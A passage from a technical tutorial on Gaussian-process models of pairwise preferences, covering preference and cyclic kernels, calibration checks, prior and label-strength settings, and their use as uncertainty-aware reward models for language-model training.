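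c = (K_pref + (v₀ + v₁)I)⁻¹ y

The posterior mean of the score of any item z is then

Σᵢ cᵢ (k(z, xᵢ) − k(z, xᵢ′))

Reversing the order of the items in comparison i changes neither the score of z nor the variance. The reversal flips the sign of the comparison's target and of row i and column i of K_pref, except for the diagonal entry, where the two changes cancel. Both cᵢ and the bracket that multiplies it therefore change sign, which leaves their product the same. There is no reason to enter a comparison in both orders, and doing so would count it twice.

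Indirect comparisons now affect the predictions. Suppose three answers have unrelated features, and A beats B and B beats C, once each. With ε = 0.1, s = 5 and k(x, x) = v₀, the formulas give posterior mean scores of 2.43 for A, 0 for B and −2.43 for C. The predicted chance that A beats C is 98%, although nobody compared them. The predicted chance that A beats B is 87%, down from 93% after A's win alone, because B's win over C raised B's score.

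These results follow from the regression formulas. Houlsby and colleagues used a probit likelihood, as did Benavoli and Azzimonti, so their experiments support the kernel but do not test the closed-form targets.

### Preferences that form cycles

A utility function is the wrong model if preferences are cyclic, such as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chau and colleagues suggest this could happen if people use different criteria for different choices. For example, a detail in the description of item C may matter when a person compares C with A but not when they compare it with B. Chau and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of search-engine evaluation, in which cases without an overall winner (an item that beats every other more than half the time) far outnumbered cases with one.

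Their model keeps antisymmetry and gives up transitivity. It uses the kernel

k_E((x, x′), (y, y′)) = k(x, y) k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′) k(x′, y)

which earlier work on relations between objects had introduced. Swapping one pair reverses the sign, so the correlation between (x, x′) and (x′, x) is again −1. Chau and colleagues prove that, with a suitable base kernel such as the squared-exponential, functions built from k_E can approximate any continuous antisymmetric function that vanishes at infinity. If k is linear, the log-odds take the form φ(x)ᵀAφ(x′), where the matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A.

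Researchers working on language models have arrived at the same form. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response an embedding and combines two embeddings through an antisymmetric matrix. The paper proves that this model can represent any antisymmetric table of preferences, including cyclic ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on that model because Bradley-Terry rules out cycles.

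The single-function variant works with k_E as it does with the preference kernel, and entry order does not matter, but the two kernels can give very different predictions. The table shows calculated values for the earlier example of three answers with unrelated features, with k_E scaled so that each pair has a prior variance of 2v₀.

| Labels | Prediction | Preference kernel | Kernel that allows cycles |
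|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C | A beats C | 98% | 50% |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A beats B | 50% | 93% |

When features are unrelated, the cyclic kernel can't be used to predict how A compares with C from their results against B. This is a drawback of its flexibility, and it matters most when there are few comparisons. When the three answers form a cycle, the preference kernel can only give them equal scores.

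Chau and colleagues compared four methods, fitting all the Gaussian processes with Laplace's approximation. In simulations with 30 items and five features, each item belonged to a hidden group, and the groups determined which of several utility functions decided a comparison. As the number of groups rose from one to five, the utility model became less accurate, while the cyclic model's accuracy was relatively stable. The utility model did better when there was one group and few comparisons. The next table shows the percentage of held-out outcomes each method predicted correctly on real data, averaged over 20 splits.

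| Data | Cyclic kernel | Preference kernel | Gaussian process on joined pairs, both orders | Logistic regression on joined pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78 | 51 | 72 | 71 |
| Fights between flat lizards | 83 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| American football, 2000–2018 | 59 | 51 | 58 | 65 |
| Citations between computer-science papers | 74 | 66 | 70 | 62 |

The cyclic kernel beat the preference kernel on all four, although the difference for the lizards was not statistically significant. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are common in real data.

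The last column weakens that conclusion. Logistic regression on both orders gives the second item's features the opposite weights to the first's, because the data are symmetric. Its log-odds are therefore wᵀ(φ(x) − φ(x′)), which is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility function. This model cannot represent cycles either, yet it scored 71% on the chameleons and had the best result on football. Something else must explain the preference kernel's near-chance results on those two data sets, such as the choice of kernel or the fitting of its length-scale. The citations give better evidence for cycles, because both utility models did worse on them than both flexible ones. None of the four data sets contains a person's judgments of which item is better.

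Apparent cycles can also come from combining several consistent rankings. Suppose one judge ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation for cycles in the choices of language models. Where it is correct, a separate utility function for each judge or ordering would describe the data better than a cyclic kernel, and would still give every answer a score. Benavoli and Azzimonti similarly argue that it is more informative and accurate to model the source of an apparent inconsistency than to assume that the person is irrational.

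### Choosing how to enter the data

The table lists what each approach guarantees, for users who enter each comparison once.

| Input and update | Antisymmetric | Transitive | Score for a single item | Entry order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined pair, ordinary kernel, two functions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Feature difference, linear kernel without constant, two functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the winner always comes first |
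| Single items, two functions | Yes, if the higher score wins | Yes | Yes, relative to the opponents it met | No |
| Preference kernel, one function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyclic kernel, one function | Yes | No | No | No |

For a reward model, the preference kernel with the single-function variant is the sensible default. It gives every answer a score, handles similar answers correctly and doesn't require the user to choose an order for each pair. Entering single items is worth trying when labels are very noisy, opponents are assigned at random and only the ranking matters. A user who suspects cycles can fit the cyclic kernel to the same training data and check whether the cycles disappear when each judge has a separate model. Switching is then justified only if the cyclic kernel predicts held-out comparisons clearly better. The two-function update on pairs is reasonable with feature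 differences if the winner always comes first, but its prior variance needs to shrink for similar answers, so k(a, a) can no longer equal v₀ at every input.

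## Setting the prior and label strength, and checking calibration

The user has to choose the prior count ε and the label strength s, whichever way the comparisons enter the model. These numbers determine how confident the model's predictions are after a few labels. To check whether that confidence is justified, the user needs to measure how well the predicted probabilities match the judges' choices.

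### Measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if outcomes that it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The user sorts held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) |wᵢ − qᵢ|

where bin i holds nᵢ of the n comparisons, qᵢ is the average prediction in the bin, and wᵢ is the share of its comparisons in which the predicted item won. The order of the items in a pair is arbitrary, so it makes sense to use the probability of the item that the model favours, which is always at least 50%. A plot of wᵢ against qᵢ is called a reliability diagram.

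A model that predicts 50% for every randomly ordered pair has an ECE near zero but doesn't indicate which item judges prefer. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, and it equals 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. If judges prefer an item 90% of the time, a prediction of 90% has an average NLL of 0.325. An underconfident prediction of 66% raises this to about 0.48, and an overconfident one of 97.5% raises it to 0.39.

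ECE is also noisy in small samples. In a bin of 20 labels with a true probability of 70%, the observed share typically differs from 70% by 8 percentage points through chance alone. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 labels in ten such bins would therefore have an ECE of about 0.08.

### What ε and s assume about the judges

An ε below 1 favours clear-cut questions, an ε above 1 favours near coin tosses, and an ε of 1 favours neither. ε is easier to interpret through how often two independent judgments of the same pair agree. If the first item wins with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over Beta(ε, ε) gives (1 + ε)/(1 + 2ε). The next table compares this rate with the one calculated from the milder Gaussian prior that the update uses.

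| ε | Agreement under Beta(ε, ε) | Agreement under the Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% |

A user who has asked some questions twice can compare the observed agreement with the last column. With a preference kernel, that column applies to pairs of unrelated answers, because pairs of similar answers have a smaller prior variance.

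In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) connect the label strength s to tempering, which means raising a likelihood to the power 1/T. They show that a tempered label acts like 1/T counts of that label, so s = 5 corresponds to T = 0.2. They also describe an argument from 2020 that gives s a literal meaning. If H people label each example and the developer discards every example on which they disagree, the likelihood of a surviving label is pᴴ. A strength of 5 therefore suits comparisons kept only because five judges agreed, while the literal value for a single person's choice is 1.

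Setting s too high makes the model overconfident. For example, after one win and one loss for the same pair, with ε = 0.1, the model predicts 50% for any value of s. But the 95% interval for the probability is 14% to 86% for s = 1, 25% to 75% for s = 5, and 43% to 57% for s = 100, which is too narrow for two contradictory answers.

Lowering ε and raising s both make the model more confident in the labels it has observed, and to some extent one can replace the other. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues with 100 classes and a uniform prior, a single label raises the expected probability of the observed class to only 2%. Either a temperature of T = 0.01 or a prior count of 0.01 raises it to 50.5%. They tested both approaches with Bayesian neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The networks did best at T = 0.001 with the usual likelihood, but changing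 the temperature made little difference with the Gaussian targets and ε = 10⁻⁶. Such a small ε suits photographs that almost everyone labels the same way, but would be a poor choice for questions of taste.

### The limit under repeated labels

When many judges compare the same two answers and the user enters each label separately, the prediction can settle at the wrong value. In the earlier example, a 70% win rate led to a prediction of 64%. A short calculation gives the limit for any true win rate p.

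As labels accumulate, the prior drops out, and the mean of f_α approaches the precision-weighted average of its two targets,

(p m₁/v₁ + (1 − p) m₀/v₀) / (p/v₁ + (1 − p)/v₀)

The formula for f_β has p and 1 − p exchanged. Write d for m₁ − m₀ and r for v₁/v₀. Subtracting one limit from the other gives

limit of the log-odds = d r (2p − 1) / [(p + (1 − p)r)(1 − p + pr)]

For ε = 0.1 and s = 5, d is 5.04 and r is 0.0747. If p is 0.6, the numerator is 0.0753 and the denominator is 0.630 × 0.445 = 0.280. The log-odds therefore approach 0.269, which corresponds to a probability of 0.567. The correct log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

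In the single-function variant, every target is either d or −d and all targets have the same noise variance, so the log-odds converge to d(2p − 1). The table lists the limits for several settings.

| True win rate | Two functions, ε = 0.1, s = 5 | Two functions, ε = 0.1, s = 1 | Two functions, ε = 0.01, s = 1 | Two functions, ε = s = 1 | One function, ε = 0.1, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% | 60.9% | 64.7% | 53.9% | 73.3% |
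| 80% | 74.4% | 81.6% | 90.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 97.5% | 65.8% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 69.8% | 99.4% |

The bias can move predicted win rates toward 50% or away from it. With ε = s = 1, the predicted win rate stays below 70% even if every judge agrees. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the model turns a moderate preference into a strong one. The settings ε = 0.1 and s = 1 happen to work well with two functions for win rates up to 90%, but with one function they turn 80% into 88%. For the single-function variant, ε = 0.3 and s = 1 work better, giving limits of 59%, 76% and 82% for the first three rows.

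Each label adds a fixed amount of precision, so as labels accumulate, the posterior variance goes to zero and the posterior concentrates on a wrong value. For example, with ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the 95% interval after 600 wins in 1,000 labels runs from 55.4% to 57.9%, which excludes the true 60%.

A similar bias occurs when fitting histograms. Csanád, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of χ² Variants for Poisson-Distributed Data and Ratios*, simulated 400,000 bins with an average of 100 counts each and fitted a constant. A common method, which estimates each bin's variance from its observed count, gave 98.99 with a standard error of 0.016. This is about 60 standard errors too low, because bins that happen to be low get more weight. Adding bins shrinks the standard error but not the bias. A fit with the Poisson likelihood, which reduces to the average count, gave 100.00. The noise variance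 in the two-function update also depends on the observed outcome, but this is only part of the problem, since the single-function variant has constant noise and is still biased. Averaging fixed targets also causes bias, because the average is linear in p and the true log-odds are not.

### Pooling repeated labels

Hobbhahn and Hennig's remedy is to add up the labels before transforming them, which gives counts of ε + sn₁ and ε + sn₀ for a pair with n₁ wins and n₀ losses. *Efficient learning of smooth probability functions from Bernoulli tests with guarantees* (2018) also starts from summed counts when yes-or-no tests are repeated at one input.

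As a count c grows, its noise variance v approaches 1/c and its target approaches log(c). The prior's effect vanishes because it is proportional to v, while the target grows only logarithmically. The difference between the two functions then approaches log(n₁/n₀), which itself approaches log(p/(1 − p)), so the bias at that input disappears.

In the single-function variant, the user puts all repeats of a pair in the same order, takes the difference between the two pooled targets, and sums their noise variances. Pooling also leaves one matrix row per distinct pair instead of one per label.

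Pooling does not correct a label strength that is too high. The next table shows the calculated result for 600 wins in 1,000 labels, using two functions with ε = 0.1.

| Entry of the labels | Predicted probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, s = 5 | 56.7% | 55.4% to 57.9% |
| Separately, s = 1 | 60.9% | 58.8% to 63.0% |
| Pooled, s = 5 | 60.0% | 58.7% to 61.4% |
| Pooled, s = 1 | 60.1% | 57.0% to 63.1% |

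The last interval nearly matches the standard confidence interval for 600 successes in 1,000 independent trials. With s = 5, the interval is narrower by a factor of about √5, as if there had been 5,000 judges. Users who pool independent judgments should therefore set s to 1.

Most comparison datasets contain few exact repeats. If many judges compare similar but not identical pairs, the kernel still averages their targets, and with enough data in a small region the prediction approaches the same biased limit. These pairs can't be pooled as identical inputs, so the user has to choose suitable values of ε and s or apply a correction afterwards.

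### Choosing ε from data

Users normally set kernel parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. This fails for ε because changing ε changes the targets, so the user would be comparing the densities of different data. Milios and colleagues explain that a larger ε moves the targets of different classes closer together, which makes them easier to fit with a zero-mean prior.

Maximising the marginal density of the pseudo-observations can select an ε at which a label has almost no effect. For one positive label at an isolated input with s = 5, the log marginal density of the two pseudo-observations is −8.0 at ε = 0.1, −4.4 at ε = 1 and +2.0 at ε = 100. Of these three values, maximisation would select ε = 100, where the label moves the predicted probability from 50% to only 50.6%.

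Milios and colleagues instead chose the ε with the lowest NLL on the training labels. They plotted training and test NLL for four data sets, with ε between 0.001 and 0.1, and in each data set the same ε minimized both. No single ε was best for all data sets. Training NLL can mislead when the kernel is flexible enough to fit each label individually, because the model can then achieve a low NLL by reproducing the labels it was trained on. It is safer to set aside a tenth of the training data, as Williams and colleagues did, and pick the ε with the lowest average of NLL and ECE on it.

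The marginal likelihood is not fully reliable for choosing the kernel either. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* applied the 2018 targets to four classification problems with three kernels each. The kernels' ranking by marginal likelihood matched their ranking on test data for only one problem, on the stability of electrical grids. In the clearest reversal, on a problem about faults in steel plates, the kernel with the worst marginal likelihood had the lowest ECE and, narrowly, the highest accuracy.

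### Evidence from classification

Milios and colleagues tested the method on nine public data sets, six with two classes and three with between 5 and 26. The training sets ranged from about 11,000 to four million examples. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

- variational Gaussian process classification, which approximates the posterior under the proper likelihood
- Gaussian process regression on the raw labels
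- kernel ridge regression, a related method without a posterior

They recalibrated the last two with Platt scaling, which passes a score f through σ(af + b) and fits a and b on held-out data. This required setting aside 20% of the training examples, which the Dirichlet-based method could use for training.

On error rate, NLL and ECE, the method tended to fall between full classification and plain regression, though it sometimes beat full classification. The reliability diagrams showed that both it and full classification were well calibrated without any correction, while plain regression needed Platt scaling. The researchers used ε = 0.01 for most of the two-class data sets, even though the repeated-label limit is too extreme at that setting. The bias may therefore matter less when labels are spread over many different inputs.

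The large speed-up that Milios and colleagues reported over variational classification has not held in every implementation. Williams and colleagues repeated seven of the nine tests, and their Dirichlet-based version took between 4 and 122 times as long to fit as the variational one. On the largest of the seven data sets, with 120,000 training examples, it took 5,587 seconds, compared with 46 for the variational version. The variational method can process the data in small batches, which probably explains much of the difference.

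The Dirichlet-based method was more accurate overall in this comparison. It reached 88% on a set of brain recordings, against 81% for the variational classifier, and 99% on a set of motion-capture data, against 97%. On the other five datasets, the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other.

On the same seven data sets, Williams and colleagues' new method had a slightly lower NLL than the Dirichlet-based method on four, the same NLL on two, and a higher NLL on one (0.16 against 0.12 for recognising letters). On three small data sets, with fewer than 300 examples each, the two methods had similar accuracy and the new method had slightly lower ECE.

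The reported ECE figures need some caution. One data set has an accuracy of 99%, an NLL of 0.02 and an ECE of 0.05, but under the stated definition, ECE cannot exceed the sum of the NLL and the error rate, which is 0.03 here. The comparison between methods may still hold, since the same calculation presumably applied to all of them.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to human judgments. They simulated three classes and increased the overlap between them, so that more inputs could belong to several classes. Values of ε close to zero worked well when the classes were separate, and larger values gave better accuracy and calibration when they overlapped. The limits calculated above are consistent with this, since with s = 1 a smaller ε pushes predictions for uncertain cases towards 0 or 1. Their own method also makes predictions more extreme when labels are treated as more certain.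 It replaces each label with a probability vector that mixes certainty in that label, with weight λ, and a uniform distribution, with weight 1 − λ. For two classes, the prediction for a repeated pair with a 60% win rate would approach 64% with λ = 0.9 and 74% with λ = 0.99.

Wang and colleagues tested their probe on noisy labels. They used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images whose colours, sizes and shapes are known exactly, and trained small neural networks to recognise some of these properties. They then fitted the probe to a network's activations, with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior and s = 5. To make a concept fuzzy, they randomly changed positive labels to negative, so that a positive example kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

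The baseline was a set of 100 logistic regression classifiers trained on random resamples of the same observations, with the spread of their predictions treated as uncertainty. The Gaussian process probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the true label probabilities at every sample size. When the true probability was 0.5, from eight observations onwards about half of the resampled classifiers gave predictions near 0 and half near 1, so only their average was close to correct. The Gaussian process probe's predictions gathered around 0.5 as its uncertainty fell.

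This is good evidence that the method can recognise noisy labels. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because correlation can stay high even when the probabilities are systematically stretched or shrunk. If every prediction equalled its repeated-label limit, true probabilities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% would be predicted as 31%, 50%, 69% and 99%, and the correlation would still be 0.99.

The classification tests support the Gaussian targets as a practical substitute for the exact likelihood when each input has its own label. Comparisons differ in ways that none of these experiments covers. One answer appears in many pairs, so an unusual answer can cause errors in all of them at once. The log-odds must change sign when the two items are swapped, and a preference kernel gives a pair of similar answers a much smaller prior variance than the tests used. Judges' disagreement also makes comparison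 labels noisier than those in most benchmarks, and the choice of ε matters most when labels are noisy.

### Checking a model of comparisons

A user with a few hundred comparisons can hardly spare many for testing. Gaussian process regression offers a way round this, because the prediction for each label without that label has an exact formula. For the single-function variant, let C = K_pref + (v₀ + v₁)I, let Q be its inverse, and let c = Qy as before. Leaving out comparison i, the log-odds for its pair have

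mean = yᵢ − cᵢ/Qᵢᵢ

variance = 1/Qᵢᵢ − (v₀ + v₁)

For two functions, the user applies the same formulas to each function with its own noise variances, adds back the prior mean, then subtracts one mean from the other and adds the variances. Converting the results to probabilities gives an NLL on held-out labels without another matrix inversion. If each row pools the repeats of a pair, leaving out a row leaves out all of them together, as it should.

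It is best to compare only a few settings this way, because *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* found that a related leave-one-out score often gave overconfident models when used to fit many kernel parameters to small data sets. The user should also hold out whole answers, along with every comparison that involves them. Leaving out single comparisons tests predictions only for answers that also appear in the training pairs, whereas a reward model has to score new answers.

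Swapping the items in a pair tests both the code and the judges. The predicted probabilities for the two orders should add up to 1. If they don't, the fault is probably in the kernel or in how the user entered the pairs. Showing judges some pairs in both orders tests whether position influences them. If they pick whichever answer comes first in 60% of 200 showings, this is unlikely to be chance, and the model needs a term for position.

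Judging the same pairs twice measures how noisy the judges are. If the better answer has about a 77% chance of winning in every pair, two independent judgments of a pair agree 65% of the time. A model that predicts the winner with over 90% probability in most of these pairs implies agreement of over 80%, so its predictions are too extreme if the observed rate is 65%. With 300 repeated pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3 points. The second judgment should come from another person, or from the same person after enough time to forget the first, so that the two judgments are independent.

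Finally, the user can draw a reliability diagram from the held-out predictions, with at least a hundred labels in each bin. Separate diagrams for similar and dissimilar answers help because errors in opposite directions can cancel in a combined one. If the curve shows consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, Platt scaling can correct most of it. For comparisons, the intercept b should be zero so that swapping the items still reverses the sign of the log-odds. Only the slope a then needs to be fitted. In the single-function example with ε = 0.1 and s = 5, win rates of 60%, 80% and 90% led to predictions of 73%, 95% and 98%. A slope of 0.5 changes these predictions to 62%, 82% and 88%.

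## Using the posterior as a reward model for language models

A reward model gives each response a score, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Lambert describes the usual way to build one. The developer takes a language model and adds a linear head, a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the end of a response into a single number r. For each comparison, the developer computes r for the chosen and the rejected response, and trains the network to reduce

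−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is the negative log-likelihood of the label under Bradley-Terry, with the network as the utility function. Training updates the whole network, including the head, and developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The trained model outputs a score with no measure of uncertainty.

The closed-form alternative leaves the language model's weights frozen and uses the model only to compute embeddings. The score is then a linear function of the embedding, u(x) = wᵀφ(x), and each comparison becomes a numerical measurement of the gap between two scores. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the single-function variant gives every comparison a target of 5.04 and a noise variance of 2.58. The posterior mean of w minimises the sum over all comparisons of

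(u(chosen) − u(rejected) − 5.04)² / (2 × 2.58)

plus a penalty of ½‖w‖², which comes from a standard normal prior on each weight.

### Pairs that are already ranked correctly

The two losses differ most on easy pairs. The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart at different values of the current gap. This push is minus the derivative of the loss, so a negative number means that the comparison pulls the scores together.

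| Current gap (chosen − rejected) | Logistic loss | Squared error, target 5.04 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −1.92 |

Under the logistic loss, a pair with a large gap in the right direction always pushes the gap wider, but only very weakly. Under squared error, the same pair pulls the gap back towards 5.04. This stops scores from growing without limit, but it can damage the ranking of other pairs.

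For example, suppose that responses have only two features, accuracy and length, and that a judge always picks the more accurate one. In three comparisons the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, and in a fourth it is two units more accurate and one unit longer. The closed-form posterior gives the winner of the fourth comparison mean log-odds of 3.87. In a fifth comparison, the winner is 20 units more accurate and equally long. The model already gave this winner log-odds of 50, but squared error pulls them down to 6 by shrinking the weight on accuracy. This lowers the log-odds for the fourth pair to −0.88, so the model now ranks the wrong response higher, although the judge has made no mistakes. With the logistic loss and the same prior, the best-fitting log-odds for the fourth pair are 1.5 both before and after the fifth comparison.

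The fifth gap is extreme. A user can rule out such cases by scaling all embeddings to the same length, because two embeddings can then differ by at most twice that length. The milder version of the problem remains, because the target is the same for a narrow win and an overwhelming one.

### The fixed margin in IPO

Squared error with a fixed target also appears in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the logistic loss. In place of the gap between two rewards, it has a constant τ times

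h = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response and π_ref is the probability under the model it started from. A larger τ is supposed to keep the two models closer together.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness of this approach in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the gap between their rewards is infinite. The trained language model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ. A response can easily win every comparison by chance. If 80% of people prefer it, three judges will all prefer it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection,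 because developers regularise it, which keeps the gaps finite.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with the squared error (h − I/τ)², where the label I is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each pair counts in both orders, and swapping the responses reverses the sign of h. A single win therefore contributes (h − 1/τ)² + (−h)², which equals 2(h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. Every pair thus has the same target margin, 1/(2τ), as in the form of the loss in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). With τ = 0.1 the margin is 5, almost the same as the 5.04 above. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO becomes linear regression if the log-probabilities are linear in the features, which makes it very similar to the closed-form reward model.

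However, IPO and the reward model serve different purposes. If judges compare the same pair many times and the first response wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the average target under IPO is (2p − 1)/(2τ). The single-function variant has the same formula with d in place of 1/(2τ), d(2p − 1), but there it causes bias because the user wants log-odds. The formula is correct for IPO because IPO is designed to maximise the average win rate, which is linear in p.

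Using a single margin causes problems in IPO too. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true gap is small and weakens it for pairs whose true gap is large. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a single margin can also leave pairs in the wrong order, because IPO measures the margin relative to the starting model. If that model favours the rejected response by 8 in log-probability and the margin is 5, a model with zero loss still favours the rejected response by 3, which is odds of about 20 to 1. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero has no initial preference to overcome.

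### From embeddings to scores

The procedure for the single-function variant has five steps.

1. Run each prompt and response through the frozen language model together, and keep the embedding at the last token.
2. Subtract the average training embedding from each embedding, and rescale the results to a common length L. Call the result φ(x).
3. For each comparison, compute the feature difference a = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). Add up all the differences to get a vector g, and all the products aaᵀ to get a matrix G.
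4. Compute the posterior covariance of the weights, Σ = (I + G/v)⁻¹, and their posterior mean, w̄ = (t/v) Σg. Here t is the target m₁ − m₀, and v is the noise variance v₀ + v₁.
5. Score a new response x by w̄ᵀφ(x), with variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). For two responses whose features differ by δ, the gap has mean w̄ᵀδ and variance δᵀΣδ.

The length L gives each score a prior variance of L². Setting L² to v₀ = 2.40 is the natural starting point, but it may be too small for responses to the same prompt. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the prior variance of their log-odds is 2 × 2.40 × 0.1 = 0.48, so the prior puts 95% of its weight on win probabilities between 20% and 80%. The leave-one-out score from the previous section is one way to choose L.

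The two-function update uses the same g and G, because the differences already put the winner first. If each function gets half of the prior variance, the weights of f_α have posterior covariance (2I + G/v₁)⁻¹ and those of f_β have (2I + G/v₀)⁻¹. The posterior mean is (t/v₁)(2I + G/v₁)⁻¹g, and the covariance of the difference is the sum of the two matrices. Since v₁ is only 0.18, this version fits easy pairs much more closely to the target.

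For 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, building G takes 100,000 × 4,096² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² multiplications. Factorising the matrix in step 4 takes about 4,096³ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰, and the two-function update factorises twice. A computer that performs 10¹² multiplications a second takes about two seconds in total. G needs 134 megabytes in double precision.

Computing the embeddings takes far more work. A language model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ to process 200,000 responses of 500 tokens, almost half a million times as many as computing G. Ordinary training also sends corrections back through the network, so one pass takes about three times as much computation as the embeddings. The first fit of the closed-form model therefore reduces computation by only a factor of about three, but the user can then try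 another value of ε or add new labels in seconds.

Most of this saving comes from freezing the network. A logistic head on the same embeddings needs perhaps ten Newton steps, each taking about as much compute as the whole closed-form fit, and the total is still negligible next to computing the embeddings. The advantage of the closed form itself is again in adding new comparisons, since a logistic fit has to reweight the old ones whenever the scores change.

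### Why a policy finds the errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained is called the policy. The developer adjusts it to produce responses with high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This process favours any response with a high reward, whether the response is good or the reward model has overestimated it.

Selecting the best of several responses has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the responses are all equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score among 16 responses is 1.8 above the true value, and the highest among 500 is 3.0 above it. If the errors are larger for some kinds of response, most of the selected responses will be of those kinds. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection because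 it trains the language model to produce more responses of the kind that scored well.

A Bayesian reward model already has some protection against overestimated scores, because its posterior mean stays close to the prior mean for a response unlike any in the comparisons. A high score therefore requires evidence. If the prior and the model of the labels were both correct, the true score of the selected response would on average equal its posterior mean, and the developer would not need to correct it. In practice they are not correct. The fixed targets are biased for pairs with intermediate win rates, a label strength of 5 counts one judgment several times, and the true utility may not be linear in the embedding. A penalty on uncertainty is a precaution against such errors.

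### How to penalise uncertainty

The simplest penalty subtracts κ posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. With κ = 1.64, the model gives a 95% probability that the true score is above the result. For a single response, however, the result depends on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons cannot measure because they only give information about differences.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the added constant that comparisons cannot determine may differ between prompts. In the linear model, the part of the embedding that represents the prompt cancels out of every feature difference. The comparisons therefore provide no information about its weights, and the variance of those weights stays at the prior value.

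To see the effect on a choice, suppose response A has a posterior mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.0, and response B has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04. They also share an unknown constant for the prompt. The table shows the penalised scores for κ = 1, first for each response alone and then against a reference response with mean 0 and variance 0.09. The reference shares the same constant, but its error is otherwise independent of the others.

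| Penalty computed on | Variance of the shared constant | Score of A | Score of B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Each response alone | 9 | −1.66 | −2.01 | A |
| Difference from the reference | any value | 0.46 | 0.64 | B |

When the shared variance is large, it dominates both standard deviations and makes them nearly equal, so the penalty no longer distinguishes a well-supported response from a speculative one. In the difference from a reference r, the constant cancels. The penalised score is

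w̄ᵀδ − κ √(δᵀΣδ), with δ = φ(x) − φ(r)

The reference has to answer the same prompt, and a response from the starting model is a sensible choice. To depend less on a single response, the developer can sample several and use their average φ, because the score is linear in φ and so the score of the average embedding equals the average of the scores.

A response identical to the reference scores exactly zero. As κ increases, fewer responses score above zero, and the policy gets less reward for departing from the starting model. A large κ also rejects good responses just because they are unusual. The posterior does not determine the right value of κ, so the developer should choose it by asking judges to compare responses selected with different values.

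The same ambiguity affects ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much separately trained reward models disagree. Two members can agree on every comparison while one gives all responses to a prompt a higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, reduces this problem by adding a term to the ensembles' training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

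### Comparing uncertainty methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* compares four methods. Two leave the language model frozen. One of these trains an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on the model's embeddings, and the other, called BAY-LIN, uses a Bayesian linear head. The third method trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the network's weights. The fourth fine-tunes the model with DPO and measures how its implied rewards change when random units are switched off.

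BAY-LIN is the closest published relative of the closed-form reward model. It finds the mean of the weights with the logistic loss and a Gaussian prior, then uses Laplace's approximation for their covariance. The exact version of that approximation weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The researchers leave out these factors so that they can update the covariance as labels arrive, which leaves

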